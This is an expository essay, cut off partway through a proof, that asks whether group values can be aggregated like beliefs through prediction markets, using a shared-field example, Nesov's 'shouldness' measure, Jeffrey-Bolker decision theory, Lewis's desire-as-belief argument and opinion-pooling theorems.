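# Can Value Aggregation Be Reduced to Belief Aggregation Through Markets?

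## What would it mean to aggregate values with a betting market?

Value aggregation combines what several people want into one ranking that they can act on as a group. Belief aggregation combines several people's forecasts into one. Prediction markets already do this for beliefs by letting people bet on future events and using the market price as the group's forecast. Kalshi and Polymarket, for example, run such markets on elections, sport and many other subjects. Groups mostly aggregate values by voting, bargaining or leaving the decision to one person. Some theorists have asked whether betting could aggregate values too, and the answer depends largely on what value aggregation is supposed to accomplish.

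### Two people and a field

Ann and Ben own a field together. By the end of next year it will be an orchard, a pond or a meadow, and both of them will have to live with the result. They can influence which one they get only by deciding whether to dig. If they dig and the ground drains, they will plant an orchard. If they dig and the ground holds water, they will have a pond. If they don't dig, the field will stay a meadow.

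| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ann's utility | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's probability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A person's probabilities are numbers, summing to 1, for how likely that person thinks each outcome is. (The 0.2 that both give to the meadow is the chance that they never get round to digging.) A utility is a number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act, in the standard definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Digging rules out the meadow, so for Ann it has an expected utility of

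$$\frac{0.6 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 1}{0.6 + 0.2} = 5.5,$$

against 3 for leaving the field alone. Ann wants to dig. For Ben the same sum comes to 4.25 against 8, and Ben wants to leave it.

Ann and Ben disagree partly about whether the ground drains. If Ann accepted Ben's forecast, digging would be worth only 2.5 to her, less than the meadow, and she would side with Ben. The rest of their disagreement is about what they want. If a surveyor proved that the ground drains, so that digging was certain to produce an orchard, Ann would want the orchard and Ben would still want the meadow, and no further fact about the soil would settle their disagreement.

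An aggregation rule is any fixed procedure that turns the numbers in the table into numbers for the group. One simple rule averages the two forecasts and then adds up the two expected utilities. The averaged forecast is 0.4 for the orchard, 0.4 for the pond and 0.2 for the meadow. On that forecast, digging scores 4 for Ann and 3.5 for Ben, or 7.5 in total. Leaving the field alone scores 3 plus 8, or 11, so the group leaves it alone.

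Adding utilities is a problem because they have no natural unit. If we multiply all of Ann's by five, to 35, 5 and 15, they still describe the same preferences, since she would make all the same choices. But the group's totals become 23.5 for digging and 23 for leaving, so the group now digs. To choose between the two scales, someone has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of how much Ann's gain counts against Ben's loss, which isn't in the table. Probabilities can't be rescaled this way because they must sum to 1, which is one reason a theorist might wish values were more like them.

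### Why bet at all

A share is a contract that pays 1 dollar if a stated claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. Settlement is the step that determines what each share pays. For example, a share in the claim that the field will hold a pond at the end of next year might sell for 30 cents. Ben gives the pond a probability of 0.6, so the share is worth 60 cents to him on average, and he buys. Ann gives it a probability of 0.2, so the share is worth 20 cents to her, and she sells. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the same pressure on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where traders have a reason to push the price up if they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and down if they think it is less likely. Ann and Ben stop trading at a price somewhere between 20 and 60 cents. In dollars, that price is a number between 0 and 1 that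 draws on both forecasts, which is why people read it as the group's probability.

Where the price settles depends on how much money each trader has and how each feels about risk. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) worked out conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and found that it usually comes close under a broad class of models. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) singles out the case where each trader values money on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of wealth counts the same. The price is then the average belief weighted by budget, so it is 40 cents if Ann and Ben bring equal sums and 50 if Ben brings three times as much as Ann. The economist Charles Manski had objected that traders who are indifferent to risk can produce a price that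 only loosely constrains their average belief. Treating the price as the average belief is therefore an approximation, and richer traders have more influence on it.

The group could also ask Ann and Ben for their numbers and take the mean, but betting rewards accuracy. If Ben is wrong about the ground, he loses his stake, so he has a reason to dig a test hole before he buys and to avoid betting on subjects he knows nothing about. Markets have a good record on elections. In the national US presidential race that *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines, every market-based forecaster was more accurate than every model built on polls. Markets on single House districts did worse. They ran on Kalshi for only six days and drew little trade, so traders had little to gain by being right.

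Prices also have systematic errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on political questions are often too close to 50%, and Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, finds that Kalshi overprices combined bets on several games relative to the product of the separate prices. Researchers could find and measure these errors because the elections and games had results.

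The other attraction of betting is that inconsistency costs money. Suppose shares in the orchard, the pond and the meadow trade at 40, 40 and 30 cents. Anyone can sell one of each, collect $1.10, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens to the field. Sellers will keep doing this until the three prices sum to a dollar. This is an instance of the Dutch book theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states it, if a set of betting prices breaks the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. By a converse theorem, with some restrictions on the bets, prices that obey the axioms allow no such guaranteed loss. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million in profit from mismatched prices on Polymarket during the period it measured.

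The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that the loss is certain only if the parties actually place the bets and settle them. A market on values must meet this condition too, and the two attractions of betting depend on settlement in different ways. For the three prices to sum to a dollar, it is enough that exactly one of the three shares pays, even if that share is chosen at random. Accuracy requires more, since traders become accurate about whatever settles their shares. A market on values could therefore keep its prices summing to a dollar under almost any settlement rule, and this would be no evidence that the prices tracked anybody's values.

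### The exchange of 2025

In March 2025 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI to work independently, published a sketch of what he called coalitional agency. It treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that partly cooperate and partly compete. A person with conflicting motives would fit this description, as would a company or a country. Ann and Ben, as joint owners of a field, form a coalition of two.

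Ngo wanted procedures that still work when members act strategically. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is an average that gives more weight to more confident members, but Ngo pointed out that members can game it by anticipating one another's reports. He thought a prediction market does better because members can specialise in what they know and profit by removing inconsistencies they notice. To choose actions, he used an auction in which members bid for the right to carry out a plan.

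When he came to values, Ngo stopped using prices. Averaging the members' evaluations invites the same gaming as averaging their predictions, but here he did not think a prediction market would help, because values have no ground truth to provide feedback. He expected that a coalition would have to vote on them. (His case for a particular voting rule, and a later model in which members pay for their votes, belong to a different line of attack on the problem.)

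In the field example, suppose the group adds up utilities and can learn Ann's only by asking her. She can report 35, 5 and 15 instead of 7, 1 and 3 and get the digging she wants. Nobody could catch her in a lie, because multiplying all her utilities by five leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If she instead overstates her forecast for an orchard by betting on it, she loses money when the ground holds water and the orchard shares pay nothing.

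One reply to Ngo, apparently by Vladimir Nesov, proposed bringing values back into the market. Nesov coined the word "shouldness" for a measure obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The expected utility of an event is then its shouldness divided by its probability. The reply noted that people discuss aggregating values and aggregating probabilities as if they were separate subjects, although this formula represents both as the same kind of object. Since markets seem easier to set up for probabilities than for expected utilities, it suggested running two markets of technically the same type, one for probability and one for shouldness.

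For the field, each market would list the same three shares. Suppose the orchard and pond shares together cost 80 cents in the probability market and 78 cents in the shouldness market, while the meadow share costs 20 cents in the first and 22 cents in the second. The group's expected utility is then 78/80, or 0.975, for digging and 22/20, or 1.1, for leaving the field alone. The group therefore leaves it alone, without holding a vote or needing a market that prices expected utility directly.

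The last step is to pay the traders. At the end of next year, Ann and Ben can look at the field. If they find a pond, the pond shares in the first market pay a dollar and the rest pay nothing. But finding a pond doesn't help them settle the second market, because it shows only what happened, and the shouldness shares were about how much each outcome was worth as well as how likely it was.

The reply conceded that these could not be ordinary prediction markets. Settlement would be somewhat circular, since the shares would pay according to what the coalition eventually settles on. As a precedent, the reply offered logical induction, a theory that assigns prices to mathematical statements, including some that nobody will ever prove or refute. Deciding whether the precedent fits would take a long discussion, but the circularity is already clear. Ann and Ben are the coalition, so if Ann holds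 many orchard shares in the shouldness market, she has a financial stake in a verdict she helps decide.

The reply also conceded that different agents' values are incomparable, but argued that their priors (the probabilities they start from before seeing the evidence) are too, so any fundamental difficulty with aggregation should survive the change of notation. This seems right about the starting point, since nothing in the table determines how much weight to give Ben's forecast or his love of meadows. But if Ann and Ben bet on a hundred fields, money will drift towards the better forecaster, and a bad choice of initial weights on their forecasts will matter less and less. A bad choice of weights on their values won't be corrected in this way unless the settlement rule does it.

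### What "reduced" could mean

Ngo's view and the reply conflict less than they seem to, because "reducing" values to beliefs can mean at least three things, and someone could accept the reduction in one sense and reject it in another.

It could mean that values and beliefs have the same mathematical form. On this reading, the reduction succeeds if one can rewrite any utility function, together with a probability measure, as two probability measures without losing any of the preferences. That is a question of algebra, and Ngo's remark about ground truth does not apply to it. This reading is also the weakest of the three, because something can have the form of a belief without being one. Ann's household budget consists of non-negative fractions that sum to 1, but nobody would call it a belief about groceries. The shared form also doesn't settle the hard judgement of how much Ann's orchard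 matters compared with Ben's meadow. Rescaling Ann's numbers so that they sum to 1 cancels her factor of five, but only by adopting a convention.

A more ambitious claim is that the same aggregation rules work for both probability and shouldness. The reduction would succeed in this sense if one could take a good rule from the large literature on merging several people's probabilities, apply it to shouldness as well, and get group preferences that Ann and Ben had reason to accept. At the least, if both of them would rather leave the field alone, the group should not dig. Much of that literature covers a simpler case. For example, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) ask in *Groupthink* how a group should decide when its members have different opinions but the same values. A rule that works well in that case might work badly when the values differ too, and the only way to find out is to work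 through what the rule does to the pair of measures.

The third sense in which the reduction could hold concerns incentives. A prediction market is useful because a trader does best by finding out the truth and betting on it. A market in shouldness would have to give Ann the same reason to think hard and be honest about what she wants as the first market gives her to be honest about the soil. Ngo's objection is about these incentives, and showing that the reply's two markets are the same type of thing does not answer it. Two contracts with the same wording and arithmetic can still reward quite different behaviour if one is settled by what happens in the field and the other by the traders.

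## Can values be rewritten as probabilities?

One person's values over a finite list of outcomes can be rewritten as probabilities in a few lines of algebra. Nesov worked this out in 2009, long before the exchange with Ngo. The rewriting preserves every preference, but it requires a zero point for utility, which the preferences don't determine.

### The construction

Cara lives next door to Ann and Ben and owns a field with the same three possible futures. She gives the orchard a probability of 0.5, the pond 0.3 and the meadow 0.2, and her utilities for them are 1, 2 and 0.5. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of an outcome $x$ and $u(x)$ for its utility. An event is any set of outcomes, so digging is the event that contains the orchard and the pond. In this notation, the expected utility of an event $A$ is

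$$EU(A) = \frac{\sum_{x \in A} p(x)\,u(x)}{\sum_{x \in A} p(x)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of $A$. The numerator would look like a probability too if the products $p(x)u(x)$ were all positive and summed to 1. If some utility is zero or negative, we first add a constant to every utility that is large enough to make them all positive. This raises every event's expected utility by the same amount, so no preference changes. We then divide every utility by the average utility over all the outcomes, which for Cara is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2. This only changes the unit. Using the adjusted utilities, we define $q(x) = p(x)u(x)$.

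| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Original utility | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Probability × original utility | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Shouldness $q$ | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1 |

Writing $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ for the totals over an event, we recover the formula from the reply to Ngo:

$$EU(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)}.$$

This is (11/12)/0.8, or about 1.15, for digging and (1/12)/0.2, or about 0.42, for leaving the field alone. Cara digs, as she would have using her original numbers (1.375 against 0.5). Anyone who has both measures can recover her utilities, up to a choice of unit, by dividing $q$ by $p$.

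Since the average utility is now 1, an event's shouldness exceeds its probability exactly when Cara would welcome news of it. She would be pleased to hear she was getting a pond (shouldness 1/2, probability 0.3) and slightly disappointed to hear she was getting an orchard (shouldness 5/12, probability 0.5).

Cara also updates both measures on evidence by the same rule. If she learns that the digging will go ahead, she drops the meadow and rescales what is left. Her probabilities for orchard and pond become 0.625 and 0.375, and her shouldness for them becomes 5/11 and 6/11. The pond is still worth twice as much as the orchard. Conditioning has changed the unit of value, though, because digging now has a probability and a shouldness of 1, which makes the ratio between them 1.

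### The zero point

Adding 1 to each of Cara's original utilities makes them 2, 3 and 1.5 without changing her preferences. The products are now 1, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 2.2, so her shouldness becomes 0.455 for the orchard, 0.409 for the pond and 0.136 for the meadow. The orchard now has the most shouldness instead of the pond.

In general, if her average utility is $m$ and we add $c$ to every utility, the new measure is

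$$q_c = \frac{m\,q + c\,p}{m + c},$$

a mixture of the old shouldness and her probabilities. As $c$ grows, the mixture approaches $p$. In the other direction, the most we can subtract is 0.5, which brings the meadow's utility down to zero and gives the pond a shouldness of 0.643. The pond's shouldness can therefore lie almost anywhere between 0.3 and 0.643, and nothing Cara prefers picks out a point in that range. Her preferences do fix which events have more shouldness than probability, and how the ratios rank. A quoted price of 50 cents for a pond share in a shouldness market would tell an outsider nothing about her values until the outsider knew the zero.

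Rescaling cancels Ann's factor of five but not a shift. If she adds five to each of her utilities, her shouldness moves from 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12 to 0.72, 0.12 and 0.16. Ann's own choices are the same wherever she sets the zero of her utility scale, so the shift matters only when somebody combines her numbers with Ben's.

### Preferences over events

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which preferences rank events directly. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms and main theorem. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) contrasts it with Leonard Savage's better-known theory, in which people must rank arbitrary gambles, including impossible ones such as a coin whose landing heads would bring fine weather tomorrow. In Jeffrey's theory people rank only events such as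 "I have a swim with friends", and each event keeps the probability they already give it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* has prompted a recent defence of Jeffrey's theory on the same ground, that Savage's theory requires agents to rank clearly impossible acts.

The most distinctive of Bolker's axioms is averaging. If two events cannot both happen, then "one or the other" must rank between them. Cara's digging, for example, must rank between the orchard and the pond. Another axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose Cara likes two incompatible events equally, and we join each of them to a third event that she likes better. The two combinations will be equally good only if the original events are equally likely, since a less likely event lowers the value of its combination less. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third event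 we use. The justification is thin, as Jeffrey admitted when he said that "the axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*).

These axioms, together with some completeness and continuity conditions and the assumption that any event can be split further (by a coin toss, say), guarantee that the person's preferences can be represented by two measures. The first is a probability measure, and the second may take negative values. The person prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when the second measure divided by the first is larger for $A$. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, writes this ratio as value(A)/prob(A). Shouldness is the second measure, shifted and scaled to be positive and sum to 1. Broome instead sets the total to zero, so that good news is positive and bad news is negative, and regards the measure as a convenient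 construction, the product of probability and utility.

The representation is far from unique. Suppose we mix Cara's two measures with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$p' = \alpha p + (1-\beta)q, \qquad q' = \beta q + (1-\alpha)p.$$

If an event had the ratio $r = Q/P$ before, its new ratio is

$$r' = \frac{(1-\alpha) + \beta r}{\alpha + (1-\beta) r}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $r$ gives

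$$\frac{dr'}{dr} = \frac{\alpha\beta - (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{\left(\alpha + (1-\beta)r\right)^2} = \frac{\alpha + \beta - 1}{\left(\alpha + (1-\beta)r\right)^2}.$$

As long as both new measures stay positive, the mixing preserves every preference exactly when $\alpha + \beta > 1$. With both weights at 0.8, Cara's probabilities become 0.483, 0.34 and 0.177 and her shouldness becomes 0.433, 0.46 and 0.107, and she still ranks the pond above the orchard and the orchard above the meadow. With both weights at 0.5, the two measures coincide, so every event ties. With both below 0.5, her preferences are reversed.

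Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome states it, covers mixtures with any four weights $a, b, c, d$ that satisfy $ad - bc > 0$. The new second measure is $a$ parts of the old one and $b$ parts of $P$, and the new probability is $c$ parts of the old second measure and $d$ parts of $P$. We can therefore keep Cara's $Q$ and replace her $P$ with a mixture of one part $P$ to four parts $Q$. This preserves all her preferences, but the pond now has a probability of 46% and the orchard 43%, whereas she originally thought the orchard much more likely. This is an example of the Stanford Encyclopedia's warning that two probability functions can fit the same preferences but rank events differently by probability.

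Preferences still constrain $P$. If three outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally likely and someone prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, they must prefer "$a$ or $c$" to "$b$ or $c$", whatever the utilities. If $b$ instead has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, they can prefer "$b$ or $c$", because it is then very likely to yield $b$. An observer who saw someone with the same ranking prefer "$b$ or $c$" could therefore rule out equal probabilities.

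The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways to remove the remaining freedom. James Joyce proposes adding axioms about which events a person thinks likelier, and Richard Bradley proposes letting people rank conditional statements as well as plain ones. Bets do something similar in practice. A share in the pond attaches a dollar to the pond by contract, which is the sort of artificial gamble that Jeffrey left out, so we can learn more about Ann's probabilities from her trades than from her feelings about fields. Her trades can still partly reflect utility if a dollar is worth more to her in some outcomes than in others. Financiers call prices that include such differences risk-neutral probabilities.

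### Rotating the arrows

The freedom is easier to see in a drawing. Each event is an arrow from the origin, with probability on the horizontal axis and probability times utility on the vertical axis. Cara's arrow for the orchard ends at (0.5, 0.417), and her arrow for the pond ends at (0.3, 0.5). Laying these two end to end gives the arrow for digging, which ends at (0.8, 0.917). An event's expected utility is the slope of its arrow, so she prefers whichever event's arrow points further anticlockwise.

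If all that matters is the order of the arrows, we can stretch, slant or rotate the whole drawing, as long as we don't flip it over or rotate it so far that some event gets a negative probability. Adding a constant to all the utilities slants the drawing upwards without changing the probabilities. Rotating the drawing changes both the utilities and the probabilities.

Consider a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In the left world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, worth 1 to her, and the right path leads to bandits, worth −1. In the right world, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. She gives each path a probability of one half, independently of the world. Turning the drawing anticlockwise by 30 degrees replaces $P$ with $P\cos 30° - Q\sin 30°$ and $Q$ with $P\sin 30°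 + Q\cos 30°$. (Here $Q$ is plain probability times utility, with no shift to make it positive.)

| Event | P before | Q before | Utility before | P after | Q after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world (city) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| Left path, right world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Right path, left world (bandits) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
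| Right path, right world (village) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The traveller goes left in both versions, and she ranks the four destinations in the same order. (The new probabilities sum to 0.87, but dividing both measures by 0.87 would fix this.) Her beliefs, however, have changed. Before the rotation, her choice of path was independent of which world she was in. After it, she gives the left world a 25% chance if she goes left and a 69% chance if she goes right, as though going left were evidence against the world where left is the better path. She still goes left because the gap between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in the left world, but only from 1 to about 1.45 in the right world.

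It is hard to say what the rotated traveller could be thinking, since her path has no influence on which world she is in. This oddity is related to a standard complaint about Jeffrey's theory, which Broome illustrates with twins who think alike, each choosing whether to be nice or nasty to the other. You do better by being nasty whatever your twin does, but if you are nice your twin probably is too, so the theory gives being nice the higher utility. Most people think this confuses evidence with cause. Broome accepts the complaint against the theory as a guide to decisions, but argues that the theory still works as an account of what would be good, because it would be better for you if you turned out to be nice. Aggregating values mainly requires an account of what would be good, although Ann and Ben also have to decide whether to dig.

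### What the rewriting leaves undone

The construction requires utilities that are bounded below, because otherwise adding a constant can't make them all positive. In Jeffrey's theory, we can often meet this condition by changing $P$. As Broome explains, a utility function that is unbounded in only one direction can always be transformed into a bounded one. If it is unbounded in both directions, no transformation helps and the probabilities are unique. Whenever we can rewrite a person's values as a probability measure, we can mix that measure into $P$ to get a different set of beliefs that fits the same preferences.

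Even when the rewriting succeeds, $Q$ is a probability measure only in the sense that it obeys the axioms. If a thousand people had fields like Cara's and her forecasts were accurate, about 500 would end up with orchards and 300 with ponds. The orchard's shouldness of 5/12 doesn't correspond to any such frequency. One could build a roulette wheel with those odds, but only after working out $Q$ by other means, so spinning it would reveal nothing new about what Cara wants. Settling shouldness shares according to what happens to the field would be worse, because traders would bid the prices towards the probabilities. $Q$ would then equal $P$, and every act would have an expected utility of 1.

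### Believing that something is good

On a bolder proposal, a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Ann and Ben would then not need a second measure over the orchard, the pond and the meadow. They would assign a probability to "It would be good for the field to stay a meadow", just as they do to "the ground drains", and the group could combine those probabilities the same way it combines its forecasts.

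The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute this proposal in his 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*. He was defending David Hume's view that people are moved entirely by desire and that belief only shows them how to get what they want. His opponent offers a hiring decision as a counterexample. You must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. The opponent says you might vote for Meane simply because you believe it would be good.

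Lewis gave a shorter argument in a 1996 sequel. Let $A$ be the claim that the field stays a meadow and $A^\circ$ the claim that this would be good. Let $C$ be Ben's probabilities, and let $V(A)$ be the strength of his desire for $A$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, $V(A) = C(A^\circ)$, and this holds whatever evidence Ben has.
2. Suppose Ben learns $A$. The thesis still holds, so his desire for $A$ is now $C(A^\circ \mid A)$, the probability of $A^\circ$ given $A$.
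3. Learning that $A$ is true should not change how desirable $A$ is, since in valuing $A$ Ben was already considering how things would be if it were true. Later writers call this premise Invariance.
4. Therefore $C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ)$. Whether the field stays a meadow and whether that would be good must be independent.
5. Ordinary evidence can destroy this independence, so the thesis cannot go on holding as Ben learns.

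For the last step, suppose Ben gives $A$ and $A^\circ$ a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. He then learns that at least one of the two is true, which rules out the combination in which both are false. The probability of $A^\circ$ is now 2/3, but the probability of $A^\circ$ given $A$ is still 1/2. Steps 1 to 4 require these numbers to be equal.

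Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that loosening the thesis doesn't help much. If desire only had to be close to the belief, or proportional to it, suitable evidence could still drive the two far apart. For a group, Lewis's result would mean that the price in a market on $A^\circ$ could at best temporarily match the strength of the group's desire for $A$. Some later news would move the price and the desire by different amounts, even if every trader were rational.

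### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the evidence in Lewis's last step, "Either the field stays a meadow or that would be good", is peculiar because it mixes a fact about the field with a claim about value. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and calculate a person's probability for the world by multiplying the probabilities of the two states. Learning a purely factual claim then doesn't change any purely evaluative belief. If Ben learns that the field will stay a meadow, his probability that this would be good remains one half. The desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance can both hold as long as $A$ and the evidence are factual and $A^\circ$ is evaluative.

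Bradley and List see no reason to accept Invariance when facts and values are correlated. They imagine judging decathletes when it is uncertain how much each event should count. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer a standard that favours jumpers, but would prefer a different one on learning that they will sprint well. On Bradley and List's diagnosis, three claims are jointly inconsistent, and nobody needs to hold all three: desire always matches belief in goodness, learning $A$ never changes the desire for $A$, and facts are sometimes correlated with values.

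*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and rejects Invariance. Jeffrey measured desirability as the value of news, so anything already certain has desirability zero. The desirability of surviving the day therefore shrinks towards zero as you become sure that you will. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, answers that this is a dispute about units. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with values 1 and −1, and you learn that you are in the worse one. Its desirability is −1 if the worlds keep their values, but 0 if the zero moves to whatever is now certain. Both conventions make sense, but switching between them causes trouble. Cara's measures follow a version of the second convention, which is why digging had a ratio of 1 once she had learned of it. The desire-as-belief thesis, however, needs a fixed scale, with certain badness at 0 and certain goodness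 at 1, so Schwarz's point seems to favour Lewis. Rescuing the thesis then rests mainly on separating facts from values.

The independence that protects the thesis from Lewis's argument is a problem for a group that wants to bet on values. If no factual evidence can change anyone's probability that the meadow would be good, then nothing the traders can observe, including the field itself, can settle a share in that claim, and no factual news should move its price. If facts and values are correlated instead, observations can affect the price, but then the group must expect its desire for the meadow to change when it learns that it will have one.

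A group can also lose the separation even when all its members have it. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.8 to "the ground drains" and 0.8 to "an orchard would be good", Ben gives 0.2 to each, and both treat the claims as independent. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 for each claim and 0.34 for both together (the average of 0.64 and 0.04), but independence would require 0.25. If the group learned that the ground drains, it would raise its probability that an orchard would be good from 0.5 to 0.68, although neither Ann nor Ben thinks the two claims are related.

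### Degrees of goodness

The thesis also has a simpler problem, unrelated to updating. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* describes a sailing trip on which two friends fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving the first would be good, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save one. If desire equals the probability of goodness, your probability that saving both would be good must be close to 2, but probabilities cannot exceed 1. To avoid this, you would have to be less than half sure that saving the first friend would be good. With six friends overboard, that probability could be at most 1/6. The example assumes that the worst case, in which everyone drowns, has a desirability of zero, and the thesis itself requires some such zero point.

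Goodness must therefore come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot C(A \text{ is good to degree } i).$$

This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thought that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it. But it doesn't fully turn values into beliefs, because the formula multiplies probabilities, which are beliefs, by degrees of goodness, which are utilities under another name. Ann and Ben would need to agree on what one degree amounts to before they could pool their opinions about how good the orchard is.

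Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by reinterpreting "good". Lewis assumed that $A^\circ$ was the same claim for everybody and at all times. If "the meadow is good" means roughly "I approve of the meadow", the claim changes with the speaker and the speaker's state of mind, and Lewis's proofs no longer apply. This is tolerable for a single person but awkward for a group, because Ben's probability that Ben approves of the meadow and Ann's probability that Ann does concern different claims. Ann and Ben could both be nearly certain and correct, with nothing to bet about. Hájek and Pettit acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that people who consider themselves similarly minded can treat a difference in approval as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, though Ann and Ben may not be that similar.

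Shouldness and belief in goodness are closely related. If we halve Cara's original utilities, to 0.5, 1 and 0.25, we can treat them as the probabilities that an orchard, a pond and a meadow would receive a verdict $G$, "this turned out well". Cara's overall probability of a favourable verdict is then 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, her probability of an orchard given a favourable verdict is 0.25/0.6, or 5/12. For the pond it is 1/2 and for the meadow 1/12, and these three probabilities are her shouldness. Adding a constant to her utilities and rescaling them to fit between 0 and 1 corresponds to a more lenient verdict, which is why it moves $Q$ towards $P$.

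On this reading, Cara's desire for an event $A$ is proportional to $C(G \mid A)$, her probability of a favourable verdict given $A$. Lewis's argument does not apply to this version, because learning $A$ leaves $C(G \mid A)$ unchanged whether or not $G$ and $A$ are independent. The verdict has to behave more like a lottery whose odds somebody has set to match Cara's utilities. It can't be the ordinary judgement that an outcome is good, as the sailing trip example shows.

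Ann and Ben would each need their own verdict, Ann's more favourable to orchards and Ben's to meadows. They could instead agree on a single verdict by deciding who will give it and how. Each could then forecast it, and shouldness would become a conditional belief about something that really happens. But Ann might correctly forecast that the verdict will favour the meadow and still want the orchard.

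## Why does no rule for combining probabilities meet every reasonable condition?

Since shouldness obeys the axioms of probability, a group could try to combine its members' shouldness with an opinion pool, a rule statisticians use to combine several people's probability distributions into one. Even for ordinary forecasts, no pool has every property one might want, so a group has to choose which property to give up. The best choice may be different for values than for forecasts.

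### Linear and geometric pools

Ann and Ben both give the meadow a probability of 0.2, so some of the differences between pools don't show up in their case. Their neighbor Dora has watched them put off digging for years, and she gives the orchard 0.1, the pond 0.1 and the meadow 0.8.

The linear pool takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for each event $A$:

$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A) + \dots + w_nP_n(A).$$

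The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The geometric pool uses the same kind of weights as exponents. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome $x$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$P(x) = \frac{P_1(x)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(x)^{w_n}}{\sum_y P_1(y)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(y)^{w_n}}.$$

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dora | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
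| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.311 | 0.180 | 0.509 |

The geometric pool works only if every member gives every outcome some probability, because a zero from anyone with positive weight vetoes the outcome.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, a book-length survey, assess pools by conditions such as these:

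- Event by event: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- Learning: if everyone learns the same fact, pooling first and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then pooling.
- Independence: if every member treats two events as independent, so does the group.
- Consensus: if all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.

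A stronger version of the consensus condition applies to single events as well as to whole distributions. The linear pool satisfies both versions, but the geometric pool satisfies only the weaker one. For example, pooling Ann's and Ben's forecasts geometrically gives the meadow a probability of 0.224, although both gave it 0.2. Because they disagree about the orchard and the pond, the geometric averages sum to less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the meadow's probability.

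### Why separate events force a linear pool

Only linear pools satisfy both the event-by-event condition and the consensus condition. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981. Their theorem assumes at least three outcomes and a rule that accepts any distributions the members might have.

Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof that is short enough to sketch. Let $X$ be the list of the members' probabilities for the orchard and $Y$ the list for the pond, with the remainder on the meadow. By the event-by-event condition, the group has one function for each outcome, and the three results must sum to 1:

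$$f_O(X) + f_P(Y) + f_M(1 - X - Y) = 1.$$

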